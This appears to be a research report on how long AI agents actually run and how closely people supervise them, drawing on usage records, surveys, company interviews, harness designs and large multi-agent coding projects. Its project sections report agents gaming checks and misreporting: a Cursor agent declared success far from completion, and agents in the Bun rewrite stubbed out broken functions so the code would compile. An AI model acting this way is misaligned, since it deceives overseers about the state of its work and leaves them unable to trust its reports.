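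Claude also did more per prompt for users who understood the task better. Claude rated each user's apparent understanding of the task on a five-point scale, regardless of their job title. An accountant who has never written code can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow. Prompts from novices each led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Much of that gap reflects differences in what they were doing. After Anthropic allowed for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top.

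Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved change to the code. On similar work, novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate knowledge or better reached it in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Users with more expertise therefore get longer runs from each prompt and add more to the result, which gives them a reason to stay involved. Anthropic points out that if the advantage of expertise shrank over time, it would suggest models were starting to supply the judgement users now bring. Users would then also lose less by leaving an agent alone.

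Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, another group in the pilot, found a similar division of labour. In nearly three quarters of the conversations it studied, people set the direction while Claude assisted. More than half involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. So people will give an AI important work but still direct it. The lab chose its own questions, but it also relied on Claude to answer them. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

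### Does "automated" mean "unsupervised"?

The Index's best-known figure is easy to misread. In September 2025, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' API usage involved automation patterns, often including "full task delegation". Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three quarters of *companies* used Claude for full task delegation. That version turned a share of usage into a share of companies and treated all automation as full delegation. The second change matters because, in the January figures, about three quarters of API use was automated but only 64% was directive. About one in seven automated records was a feedback loop instead.

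A person may still check what Claude produces in response to a directive request. An insurer's software might ask Claude to draft 10,000 letters, and a clerk might read each one before posting it. Anthropic would receive the same requests and return the same letters if the software posted them unread. The uses Anthropic lists include drafting replies to business emails, which somebody may well check before sending, and sorting emails into categories, where probably nobody checks each result.

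Anthropic's February figure was that about 73% of API tool calls had a human in the loop. That is probably too high, and it comes from a different sample. Still, it would be hard to reconcile with a largely automated API if "automated" meant that nobody was involved.

Some API use is surely unsupervised, but Anthropic can't tell from its records how much. The average API task in January would have taken a person less than two hours, so most unsupervised use probably consists of short jobs too.

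## What kinds of agents have companies put to work?

Most of the agents that companies have described to researchers do a short, well-defined piece of work and then pass it to a person. The evidence comes from interviews and surveys in which programmers, and people in other fields such as insurance, law and construction, explain why they set up their agents as they did.

### Ten steps, then a person

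Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and their main results cover the 86 who described a system in production or in a pilot.

Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. About 93% served people, mostly the company's own employees, and the rest served other software. Of the teams, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer.

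That last figure is how long users are willing to wait, which may be much longer than the agent runs. In the interviews, 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background, and some processed requests in batches every hour or overnight. An overnight batch may consist of hundreds of separate requests that take a few minutes each, rather than one long unsupervised run.

Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of teams rely mainly on human evaluation, though only 31 teams answered this question. Teams could choose several methods, so it is safer to read the figure as the share that use any human evaluation. About half (52%) had an AI model grade the agent's output, and most of those also used human review. The checks include testing during development, so a person doesn't necessarily read every result once the agent is in use.

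The other samples are small too. Sixty teams answered the question about steps, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. They weren't random, because the researchers found them through professional networks, social media, and events and a course linked to Berkeley. Pan and colleagues ask readers to use the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as "fixed prevalence estimates". Funders included Amazon, Google and SAP, which all sell AI products, but a finding that companies tightly limit agents' autonomy does little to help them sell more autonomous agents.

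The figures are also old. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, all much weaker than today's models. The closest later measurement comes from Anthropic's Claude Code records, which show an average of about ten actions per prompt. The similarity to Pan and colleagues' ten steps is probably a coincidence, because the Claude Code figure is an average, whereas many of the teams had deliberately set a limit.

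### Why teams gave up capability for control

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each part but can't change the plan.

The main reason for such limits was reliability, since longer runs give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete a ten-step job correctly about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a hundred-step job only 13% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their success rate usually falls more slowly, but the interviewed teams did find that errors became more common as tasks got more complex, especially when the agent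 had to combine different kinds of data.

Teams also often had no ready-made way to test whether an agent's answers were right, so they needed experts to review the answers while the teams built their own tests. Old software and existing security rules often restricted what an agent could access. Switching to a better model could cause problems too, because teams had tuned their instructions and checks to the previous one, and some kept the old model running after an upgrade.

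Companies therefore limited the damage an agent could do. One agent investigates software failures and writes a report for an engineer, but can't change the live system. Others work on a separate copy of the system, or have only the permissions of the employee using them. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, only 29 people ranked their difficulties. About eleven of them (38%) put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, and about five (17%) put compliance and user trust first.

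Short runs also gave these companies much of what they wanted. In the interviews, teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague, especially one with more urgent work. Making that agent fully autonomous would save some of the reviewer's time, but the job would still take minutes rather than days.

The study can't show whether the same teams would remove the limits if agents became reliable enough. Research prototypes in the survey took more steps than deployed systems. Pan and colleagues interpret this as teams trying out autonomy and then reducing it before release, but it may also be that the most ambitious prototypes never get released. Either explanation would be consistent with latent demand for longer runs, since people were at least interested enough to build the prototypes.

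### What Anthropic's customers automated

Anthropic's more recent *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, and they include hedge funds, trucking companies, publishers and century-old manufacturers. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) calls the study "a signal rather than a census". Anthropic also has a stake in the results, and the sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and stopped paying for it.

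Much of the published detail on individual companies comes from two 2026 articles, *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) and *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). At one construction company, a project manager used to phone every building site each morning, collect progress reports and write them up for clients. An agent can now do this, so the manager spends more time discussing important problems with clients. Another company has an agent compare applications with its policies before a human reviewer decides. At a law firm, AI writes first drafts of some documents, and junior and senior lawyers revise them together so that the juniors still learn how to judge a draft.

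Employees also used AI to build software. Faisal reports that about 80% of roughly 100 such tools automated work people had done by hand, like updating spreadsheets or chasing missing documents, and the rest replaced existing software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program that monitors filtration rates.

Many of these tools may not need an agent once they exist, so a company could get lasting automation from a short agent run. If an agent spends an afternoon writing a program that updates a spreadsheet every night, the program can do that for years. An agent that updated the spreadsheet itself would cost more and might make new mistakes.

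According to 虎嗅网, 55% of the uses whose benefits interviewees described increased the company's output, and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% mainly benefited employees, including 1% that gave them more time off. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies had eliminated jobs. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. These are all interviewees' own estimates, made without controlled comparisons, but they suggest that customers value agents for saving human work and increasing output.

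Neely, Faisal, 自由時報 and 虎嗅网 together describe more than a dozen uses, none of which involves an agent working unsupervised for days. The construction company's agent comes closest, but it repeats a short job every morning. This is only weak evidence that long unsupervised runs are rare, because the interviews were mainly about jobs and productivity. Still, a customer whose agent had worked alone for a week would have been a striking example for Anthropic and journalists to use.

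### Tools that worked but didn't catch on

Several companies built or planned something that AI could do, and then abandoned it, delayed it or struggled to get people to use it. 自由時報 and 虎嗅网 describe these five cases:

| Tool | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that lets lawyers request conflict-of-interest checks in plain language | The law firm shelved it and went back to its old process | It moved difficult cases from lawyers to the staff who run the checks, and the staff objected |
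| A program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reached the right funds, which could take 80 hours by hand | Months later, nobody was using it | Colleagues liked the prototype, but the firm still needed an outside contractor to build the official version |
| The agent that compares applications with company policy | The company deployed it, but reviewers resisted | Managers wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases, and considered offering gift cards |
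| A recruiting dashboard | A law firm's operations director dropped the idea | Ready-made software costs $30 to $100 a month, and recruiters couldn't maintain their own |
| A product interface in ten languages | An equipment maker dropped the feature | It had no support staff who spoke those languages |

An agent that could work longer might have finished the pension program or maintained the dashboard, but it wouldn't have settled the law firm's argument about who handles difficult cases or helped the equipment maker's customers when they phoned for support. Building the law firm's conflict-checking agent was the easy part, since the developer there did it in less than a week.

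The people who work with an agent can limit what a company gains from it. With help from the agent that assesses applications, some reviewers finished a case in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Neely reports that the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The company kept its existing reviewers, though, and their speed mostly determines how many cases it can handle.

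Faisal says the study's clearest finding is that reorganisation is valuable. The most valuable uses often came with changes to people's jobs, such as putting one employee in charge of a whole process or moving staff to the parts of the work that AI couldn't speed up. If that is right, many companies could gain more from redesigning the work around short runs than from making each run longer. However, companies that reorganise successfully may also be better managed in general, which may explain some of the gains.

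### What "using agents" can mean

Suppose four companies say in a survey that they use AI agents. One has a website chatbot that can look up an order, and another has an agent that checks documents before a person approves them. The third uses an agent to process 5,000 insurance claims overnight, one at a time, and the fourth has an agent that spends a week rewriting the company's invoicing program. All four answers would be true, so a rise in the total wouldn't show which kind of agent had become more common.

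The US government's figures are the most representative, but they measure AI of any kind, not just agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample every two weeks and does not sell AI products. TechInformed, reporting on a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

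A small firm counts as much as a large one in those percentages. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted companies by number of employees, the share using AI was 32% instead of 18%, because large companies use it more.

The wording of the survey question affects which companies count as using AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in "any of its business functions", so a company that uses AI only to write job advertisements can say yes. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* shows that the older question also listed "virtual agents" and voice recognition as examples of AI. A virtual agent in that sense could be a customer-service bot that takes no action on its own.

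Consultants ask about agents specifically in their surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers everything from chatbots to systems that can act "autonomously across workflows". McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if executives think their competitors are ahead. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey's survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Large companies are therefore much more heavily represented than in the Census survey.

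ITPro reports that 47% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the business. Only about two in ten were doing the same with agents, and a similar share with coding agents. The year before, 23% were scaling agents in one or two parts of the business and 62% were at least experimenting, according to *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling* (Mitchell, 2025). The two years can't be compared reliably, because the descriptions of "scaling" differ and the newer results list coding agents separately. Still, the figures don't show the jump that might be expected from the improvement in models.

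Companies that sell AI also run surveys. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations said they used agents for work with several stages, and 16% used them for processes that cross departments or run from end to end. These figures don't show how long the agents worked. An agent can read an invoice, match it to an order and schedule a payment in under a minute, and three departments could take a fortnight to approve something that an agent spent ten minutes preparing. Pan and colleagues note that LangChain, which makes software for building agents, surveyed 1,300 professionals in 2024, mainly about their motives and difficulties.

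None of these figures measures how long an agent runs. Pan and colleagues' questions about steps and acceptable waiting times come closest, but ten steps could take a minute or, if one of them starts a slow experiment, most of a day. It would be more useful to ask companies how long an agent's longest completed task took last month, how much of that time the agent spent working, and whether anyone intervened.

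### Programming, and everything else

Companies have tried agents in many industries. In Pan and colleagues' survey, builders could choose several fields for each system, and 48% chose technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. Programming dominates Anthropic's API records, but those records count actions, while the survey counts systems. A coding agent that runs commands all day can add many more actions to the records than a bank's agent that makes five lookups for each loan application, but the survey counts each as one system.

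McKinsey's figures by department are lower and closer together. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Software engineering might rank higher if McKinsey didn't also ask about coding agents separately.

Agents do much more programming than other kinds of work, partly because a computer can check much of it almost immediately. If an agent changes an invoicing program and breaks the tax calculation, a good test will fail within seconds. The agent can then read the error and try again without waiting for a person.

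Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that the agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, but that tests catch 90% of its mistakes and it can retry those steps. Only about 0.2% of steps then end in a mistake, so a hundred-step job comes out right about 82% of the time, the same as a ten-step job without the tests. The agent can therefore take about ten times as many steps before a person needs to check its work.

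Pan and colleagues' interviews offer some support for this. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a fixed plan. That agent maintained computer infrastructure, worked in an isolated environment, and had to pass rigorous automatic tests before its changes took effect.

Few other fields have tests like these. In health insurance, a team may not discover that its agent prepared a request badly until an approval comes late or a payment doesn't arrive. By then the agent could have prepared hundreds more in the same way. A reviewer can catch the problem earlier, but then the process needs a person again.

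Some financial work, such as matching payments to an account balance, is easy to check. Forecasts are harder, because software could confirm that every total is correct and still miss outdated assumptions. 虎嗅网 describes a chief investment officer who found that an AI-written financial forecast rested on such assumptions.

Customer service poses a different problem because the customer is waiting. Five of the 20 agents that Pan and colleagues studied needed to respond in real time, including voice agents that had to keep up with a human conversation. A company may want such an agent available all year, but it wants each call to end quickly. The quality of an answer can also depend on tone and context, which are difficult to test automatically.

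The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reports that many executives expect white-collar workers, particularly those outside software engineering, to need some time to learn to use the newest tools effectively. Part of the gap between programming and other fields may therefore close with practice, even if work in those fields remains harder to test.

Programming also still needs people, even with tests. A program can pass every test and still do something its owner didn't want, because tests cover only what somebody thought to check. According to Faisal, some of Anthropic's customers have moved staff into code review because agents now write code faster than people can check it.

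## What do agents sold as running for days or weeks do with the time?

Many of the agents that companies advertised in 2026 as working for days or weeks spend most of that time waiting. They act for a few minutes, then sleep until a reply, an event or a timer wakes them. Coding agents can compute for much longer, but in the clearest example, at the software company Asana, an engineer checked on the agents twice a day and reviewed every change.

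The advertising is confusing partly because "long-running" has several meanings. *Long-running Agents*, an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, distinguishes three: reasoning over many dependent steps, running as a process for hours or days, and keeping the same identity over time. *The Infrastructure Behind Agents That Run for Months* (Bronsdon, 2026) is a podcast interview with the chief executive of Inngest, which sells software for such agents and sponsors the show. He defines a long-running agent as one that exists for months and gathers its own context along the way, so an agent that works for two minutes a week could qualify.

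### A three-week purchase

In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes and picks a supplier. Once a manager approves the price, it orders the part and tracks the order until delivery. Prakash notes that "long horizon" here doesn't refer to how long the agent can work without interruption.

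With some made-up numbers, one purchase might go like this:

| Day | What wakes the agent | What the agent does | Active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock falls below the reserve level | Asks three suppliers for quotes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | The last quote arrives | Compares the quotes and recommends one | 9 minutes |
| 4 | The manager approves the supplier and price | Places the order | 3 minutes |
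| 6 | The supplier raises the price | Checks the other quotes and proposes accepting | 8 minutes |
| 7 | The manager approves the new price | Confirms the order | 2 minutes |
| 13 | The supplier offers to split the delivery | Works out whether stock will last and proposes agreeing | 5 minutes |
| 14 | The manager approves the split | Tells the supplier | 1 minute |
| 22 | The goods arrive | Checks them against the order and prepares the payment | 5 minutes |
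| 22 | The manager approves the payment | Pays the supplier | 1 minute |

The agent works for 40 minutes over 21 days, about 0.13% of the time, and never for more than nine minutes at once. The manager also supervises the purchase throughout and approves it at four points. Without those approvals the goods might arrive three days sooner, but the agent would still work for only about 40 minutes, because most of the wait is for the supplier.

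This purchase would appear in usage records as nine short stretches of work, so agents like this one could become very common without lengthening the typical turn.

### How an agent can sleep for two days

Keeping a program running for three weeks just to wait for a few messages would be wasteful, and a crash could wipe out its progress. Developers can instead use durable execution, in which the harness saves the result of each step that affects or consults the outside world. Between day 2 and day 4 of the purchase, it works roughly like this:

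1. The last quote arrives, and the harness starts the agent.
2. The agent compares the quotes and asks the manager to approve one. The harness saves the quotes, the recommendation and the request in a database.
3. The agent has nothing else to do, so the harness shuts it down.
4. Two days later, the manager clicks "approve". The harness runs the agent's program again from the beginning, but wherever it reaches a finished step, it reads the saved result and moves on. It doesn't ask the suppliers for quotes again.
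5. When the program reaches the point where it stopped, the harness gives the model its goal, the relevant history and the manager's answer. The model then places the order.

The goal that seems to last for three weeks is stored in a database. The harness supplies it each time the model runs, because the model itself retains no information from day 2.

Without durable execution, a person may have to help an agent recover from a crash. If the coding agent Pi crashes, its user looks at what happened and tells it to continue. *Pi Durable* (2026) presents a separate, experimental harness that Pi's maker, Earendil, built for agents that need to survive crashes and that several people can steer.

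Cloud companies now sell similar tools, and much of what they offer is a way for agents to wait cheaply. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". For active work that takes minutes, Cloudflare recommends its basic function for keeping an agent awake, and it offers other tools for heavier jobs. *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (tamirdresher, 2026) explains Microsoft's version, in which an agent can prepare a proposal and then pause for hours or days until someone approves it.

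### What can go wrong in the meantime

Suppose the agent sends its order on day 4 and the supplier accepts it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness has no record that the step succeeded, so it sends the order again, and the company ends up with two. In *Durable Agent*, kiberonlabs raises the same problem with payments, where a retry could charge someone twice.

morling.dev's *building durable execution engine with sqlite* explains that durable execution doesn't repeat steps that have already succeeded. But this only works if the harness managed to save the result. As tamirdresher warns, Microsoft's system can't guarantee that an action in the outside world happens exactly once. One common solution is to give the order a unique number and send the same number with every attempt, so that the supplier's software can ignore duplicates.

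Stale information is harder to notice because nothing visibly fails. tianpan.co's *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file early in a task and saves its own version much later, overwriting another program's edits without an error message. In the purchase example, the manager approves a price on day 4 that the supplier quoted on day 2. By then the supplier may have raised it, or a colleague may have ordered the same part by phone. Before ordering, the agent needs to check again both the price and whether anyone has already ordered the part, even though the harness saved the earlier answers so that it wouldn't have to repeat those steps.

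The program can also change while the agent sleeps. Suppose that on day 10, developers update the purchasing program to require a credit check before every order. When the supplier's message wakes the agent on day 13, the new program looks for the result of a credit check that never happened. The task might stop with an error, or the agent might run the check on a supplier that has already accepted the order. The company could let existing purchases finish on the old version, but then it would have to maintain two versions for weeks.

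A better model would help with only some of this. It might check with the supplier whether the first order arrived, but only if the harness reports that the connection failed.

### Salesforce's agent for goals that last weeks

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, released seven ready-made agents in September. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reports that only one, a sales agent called Hunter, used the company's new system for long-lasting goals. The other six were available immediately, but Hunter was in pilot and planned for general release in November.

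In Salesforce's example, a salesperson asks Hunter to rescue deals that might fall through before the end of the quarter. Hunter turns this into a measurable goal, makes a plan, and works out which tasks it can do itself and which need the salesperson's approval. Salesforce's system stores the agent's progress between sessions, resumes the plan when circumstances change, and adjusts to the salesperson's feedback. The company didn't specify how customers would set approval rules, so it isn't clear how much of the work Hunter would do unsupervised.

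As of mid-October, Hunter was still in pilot and had no published price, according to Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract*. Demandbase supplies Hunter with data, so its participation isn't evidence of customer demand.

Salesforce seems to expect customers to want approvals. In December it announced controls over what each agent can access and do. Its chief marketing officer gave the example of an agent that can draft an email but can't send it until she has reviewed it (quoted in Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*).

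### Always-on agents

An always-on agent stays available indefinitely and acts when an event or a schedule wakes it. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to build one, says "always-on" describes the user's experience and that the agent spends most of its time asleep.

Anthropic recommends an "event inbox", a saved list of things the agent needs to deal with. If every email or alert started the agent directly, two that arrived together could start competing work, and a crash could lose one. The rest of the design consists of timers, memory, permissions and an "outbox" for delivering the agent's work. Anthropic reports that customers "have started to ask" how to add always-on agents to their products. That is evidence of interest, but much weaker than evidence that the customers' own users want them.

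OpenAI sells always-on agents, called "dots", directly to the public. In *dots のご紹介* (2026), it describes them as able to work towards a user's goals 24 hours a day. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, can use over 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

Most examples of what dots do are errands. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with another appointment, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also found a lease and searched city websites to help with an insurance form. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, and starts a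 refund request once the user approves. The dot may watch prices for weeks, but each check involves very little work.

OpenAI's most ambitious example is a dot that helps a small business make a website and a launch video, then keeps looking for customers as the business grows. Making the website could take a lot of computing, but looking for customers is a short task that the dot repeats.

Dots are now widely available. OpenAI first offered them only on its more expensive plans, partly because they need so much computing, its chief executive told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. In December the company added them to the cheaper Plus plan and turned them on by default for large organisations. This wider availability doesn't show how many people use Dots or for what. Salesforce (2026), announcing a partnership with OpenAI, mentions more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but those are users of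 ChatGPT as a whole.

### Coding agents that keep going

Coding agents have more opportunity to run continuously because software can test much of their work. Moore (2026) reports in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* that in one week of August, Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long their coding agents can run unattended. All three also added a prompt that controls what an agent can access.

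Some of these changes still involve a lot of waiting. A Cursor agent can now pause after proposing a change to a program and resume when an automatic test fails or another program comments on the change. It then fixes the problem without a new instruction from the user.

Cursor's new "/goal" command comes closer to a long continuous run, because the agent keeps working toward an objective until it meets it. Claude Code has a command with the same name. Since the August update, a paused Claude Code goal checks in by itself after 30 minutes instead of waiting for the user to come back. These features make longer runs possible, but people might still use them mostly for jobs that take an hour.

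Asana's project is better evidence of demand because the company used agents to finish a large job it needed done. It had to rewrite its website's automated tests because the software they relied on was outdated. Up to four of OpenAI's Codex agents worked in parallel for two weeks, each in its own copy of the code, with a five-sentence prompt. Asana had expected the job to take a team at least five years.

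Moore doesn't report how much of the two weeks each agent spent working, and a set of tests may well split into many separate jobs. An engineer checked progress twice a day and approved every change before it went into the program, so the project as a whole was supervised. Still, if the engineer checked at nine and five, an agent could have worked alone for 16 hours overnight, or for 64 hours if nobody looked over the weekend. The account originally comes from OpenAI, which had an incentive to choose an impressive customer.

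### Three types of long-running product

These products do three quite different kinds of work, and a single product can do more than one of them:

| | Long continuous computation | Long waiting with short bursts of action | Scheduled repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rewriting a large set of tests | Buying parts over three weeks | Writing a report every week |
| Reported use | Asana finished a two-week project with several agents, under supervision | The consultancy West Monroe is starting to use dots, and Hunter was in pilot in October | West Monroe reports saving over 13,000 hours a year |
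| What the model must do | Stay consistent over many steps and find its own mistakes | Make good decisions in each burst and know when to ask | Do one short job reliably |
| What the harness must do | Save progress, run tests and limit spending | Save the task, wake the agent, avoid repeated actions and ask for approval | Start on time and remember what the agent has already done |

West Monroe's use of AI for weekly reports is the strongest evidence of routine use. In Salesforce's press release, West Monroe's chief information officer credits automated reporting with saving 13,000 hours, but says only that the firm is "starting to use" OpenAI's persistent agents. Over a year, that saving is 250 hours a week, which could be 500 employees each saving half an hour. The figure may also be a projection, because Salesforce announced the product on the same day.

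An agent that repeats a task on a schedule needs very little persistence. Claude Code Routines, for example, start Anthropic's coding agent on a schedule, and the user's computer doesn't have to keep a program running between runs, according to learn-traeai.pages.dev's *Long-Running Background Agents*. If one run fails, the harness can still start the next.

Better models matter even for agents that mostly wait. Anthropic attributes the recent return of these agents largely to models that better understand what users want and when to check in, and to falling costs. But a model can judge well when to ask a manager for approval and still be unable to work for three days straight. An agent that spends three days rewriting an invoicing program has to avoid repeating an approach that failed on the first day, and notice if its latest change breaks something it finished the day before. The harness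 can save notes and run tests, but the model has to work out what the notes and test results mean for the rest of the job.

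## Is long work done by one long run or by many short ones?

In the best-documented projects that took days of agent work, dozens or hundreds of agents shared the job, and most of them probably ran for no more than a few hours.

### Four ways to organise the work

If the invoicing company expects the rewrite of its program to take several days of agent work, it could give the whole job to one agent and let it run. The agent would keep the goal in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Whenever the window filled, the harness would replace older material with a summary.

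Or the harness could start an agent with an empty context window, give it the goal and the previous agent's notes, let it work until it stops, and then start another. The company could also have one agent plan the rewrite and hand pieces to short-lived workers. Or an engineer could list separate improvements to the program and give each one to its own agent.

| Arrangement | Where the goal is | If one agent fails | When a person can look |
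|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous run | In the agent's context window, and in summaries of it | The job stops, or later work builds on the mistake | At any time, but there is no natural break |
| A chain of fresh sessions | In a file that every session reads | The next session starts from the last saved work, though bad notes can mislead it | Between sessions |
| A planner with workers | With the planner, while each worker knows only its own piece | The planner reassigns the piece, but a bad plan can spoil many pieces | When a worker hands in a piece |
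| Independent agents | With the person who made the list | The other tasks carry on | Whenever an agent finishes |

More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues. An OpenAI team may have worked this way when it built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that Codex agents wrote all the code, the team reviewed proposed changes in batches, and its speaker described engineers as managers of agents.

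### A C compiler and a web browser

The builders of four large projects have published detailed accounts of them:

| Project (2026) | Agents | Elapsed time | Computing cost | What people did during the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | Hundreds at a time | About a week | Unpublished | Nothing | Shows web pages, with many bugs |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 at a time, in nearly 2,000 sessions | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Revised the tests | Works, but is slow and incomplete |
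| Rewrite of Bun | Up to 64 at a time | 11 days | About $165,000 | Monitored the agents and corrected the process | In everyday use |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens | 11 days | Roughly $300,000 for output alone | Occasionally set priorities | Complete and checked by software |

The compiler is the clearest example of fresh sessions. A C compiler translates code in the programming language C into instructions that a computer can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, explains that Claude Code normally stops after a while to ask a question or report progress. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore put it in a loop that starts a new session as soon as the last one ends, and ran 16 of these loops side by side. Each session went roughly like this:

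1. Claude starts with no memory of earlier sessions. It reads the goal from a prompt file, and then the progress notes in the project's folder.
2. It chooses a task and claims it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, so that no other agent takes the same one.
3. It does the work, combines its changes with the other agents' changes and deletes the claim.
4. The session ends and the loop starts another.

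Sixteen agents running day and night for two weeks would work 5,376 hours in total. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted at most about three hours. It cost around $10.

The finished compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. But the code it produces is less efficient than code from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. For one of the three processors, it also has to use GCC for a step in starting up Linux, because Claude couldn't get the compiler's output small enough. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, compared the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison.

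Nobody approved Claude's changes, but Carlini steered the project. He watched for common mistakes and wrote tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added checks to block such changes. The two weeks therefore don't count as unsupervised by this report's definition.

Cursor adopted planners and workers after other arrangements failed. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with a single agent and repeatedly telling it to keep going. It lost track of what it was doing and declared success when it was far from finished. Next, Lin had agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file, which each had to lock before editing. They held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three would have. They also avoided hard tasks, since none of them was responsible for the whole browser. Carlini's similar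 system may have worked better because each claim on a task had its own file, so agents didn't have to wait for a shared one.

In the design that worked, a planner splits the browser project into pieces and can create more planners for large areas. Each worker takes one piece, works on its own copy of the code, and submits the result with notes about any problems. The worker has no information about the rest of the project.

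This fleet ran for a week without intervention and made about 10 million tool calls. The resulting browser had over a million lines of code, according to Lin in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. R&D World reports that the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN in a demonstration, and quotes someone who says that what seems to be the same browser had "a lot of bugs at the end". Cursor never intended anyone else to use it.

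### A rewrite that people use, and a proof

Claude Code depends on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to do this.

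Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. About 50 automated workflows then ran over 11 days, each working through a list of jobs. At one stage, for example, the new code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the harness divided among 64 agents in groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two looked for faults in the fixes, and one applied the corrections.

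Sumner monitored the work for most of those 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the workflow rather than repairing the code by hand. Early on, agents that shared a folder interfered with one another's unsaved changes. Later, some replaced broken functions with empty stand-ins so that the code would compile. The agents probably worked for some hours with nobody watching, since they saved 306 sets of changes between 2 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

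The new version passed Bun's tests on all six supported platforms. According to Willison (2026), Claude Code has used it since June and "barely anyone noticed". Willison puts the cost at $165,000, which is what an outside customer would have paid for the same computing.

In August, Anthropic had Claude formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in enough detail for software to check every step. Anthropic says the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which others, and the agents used it to decide what to prove next.

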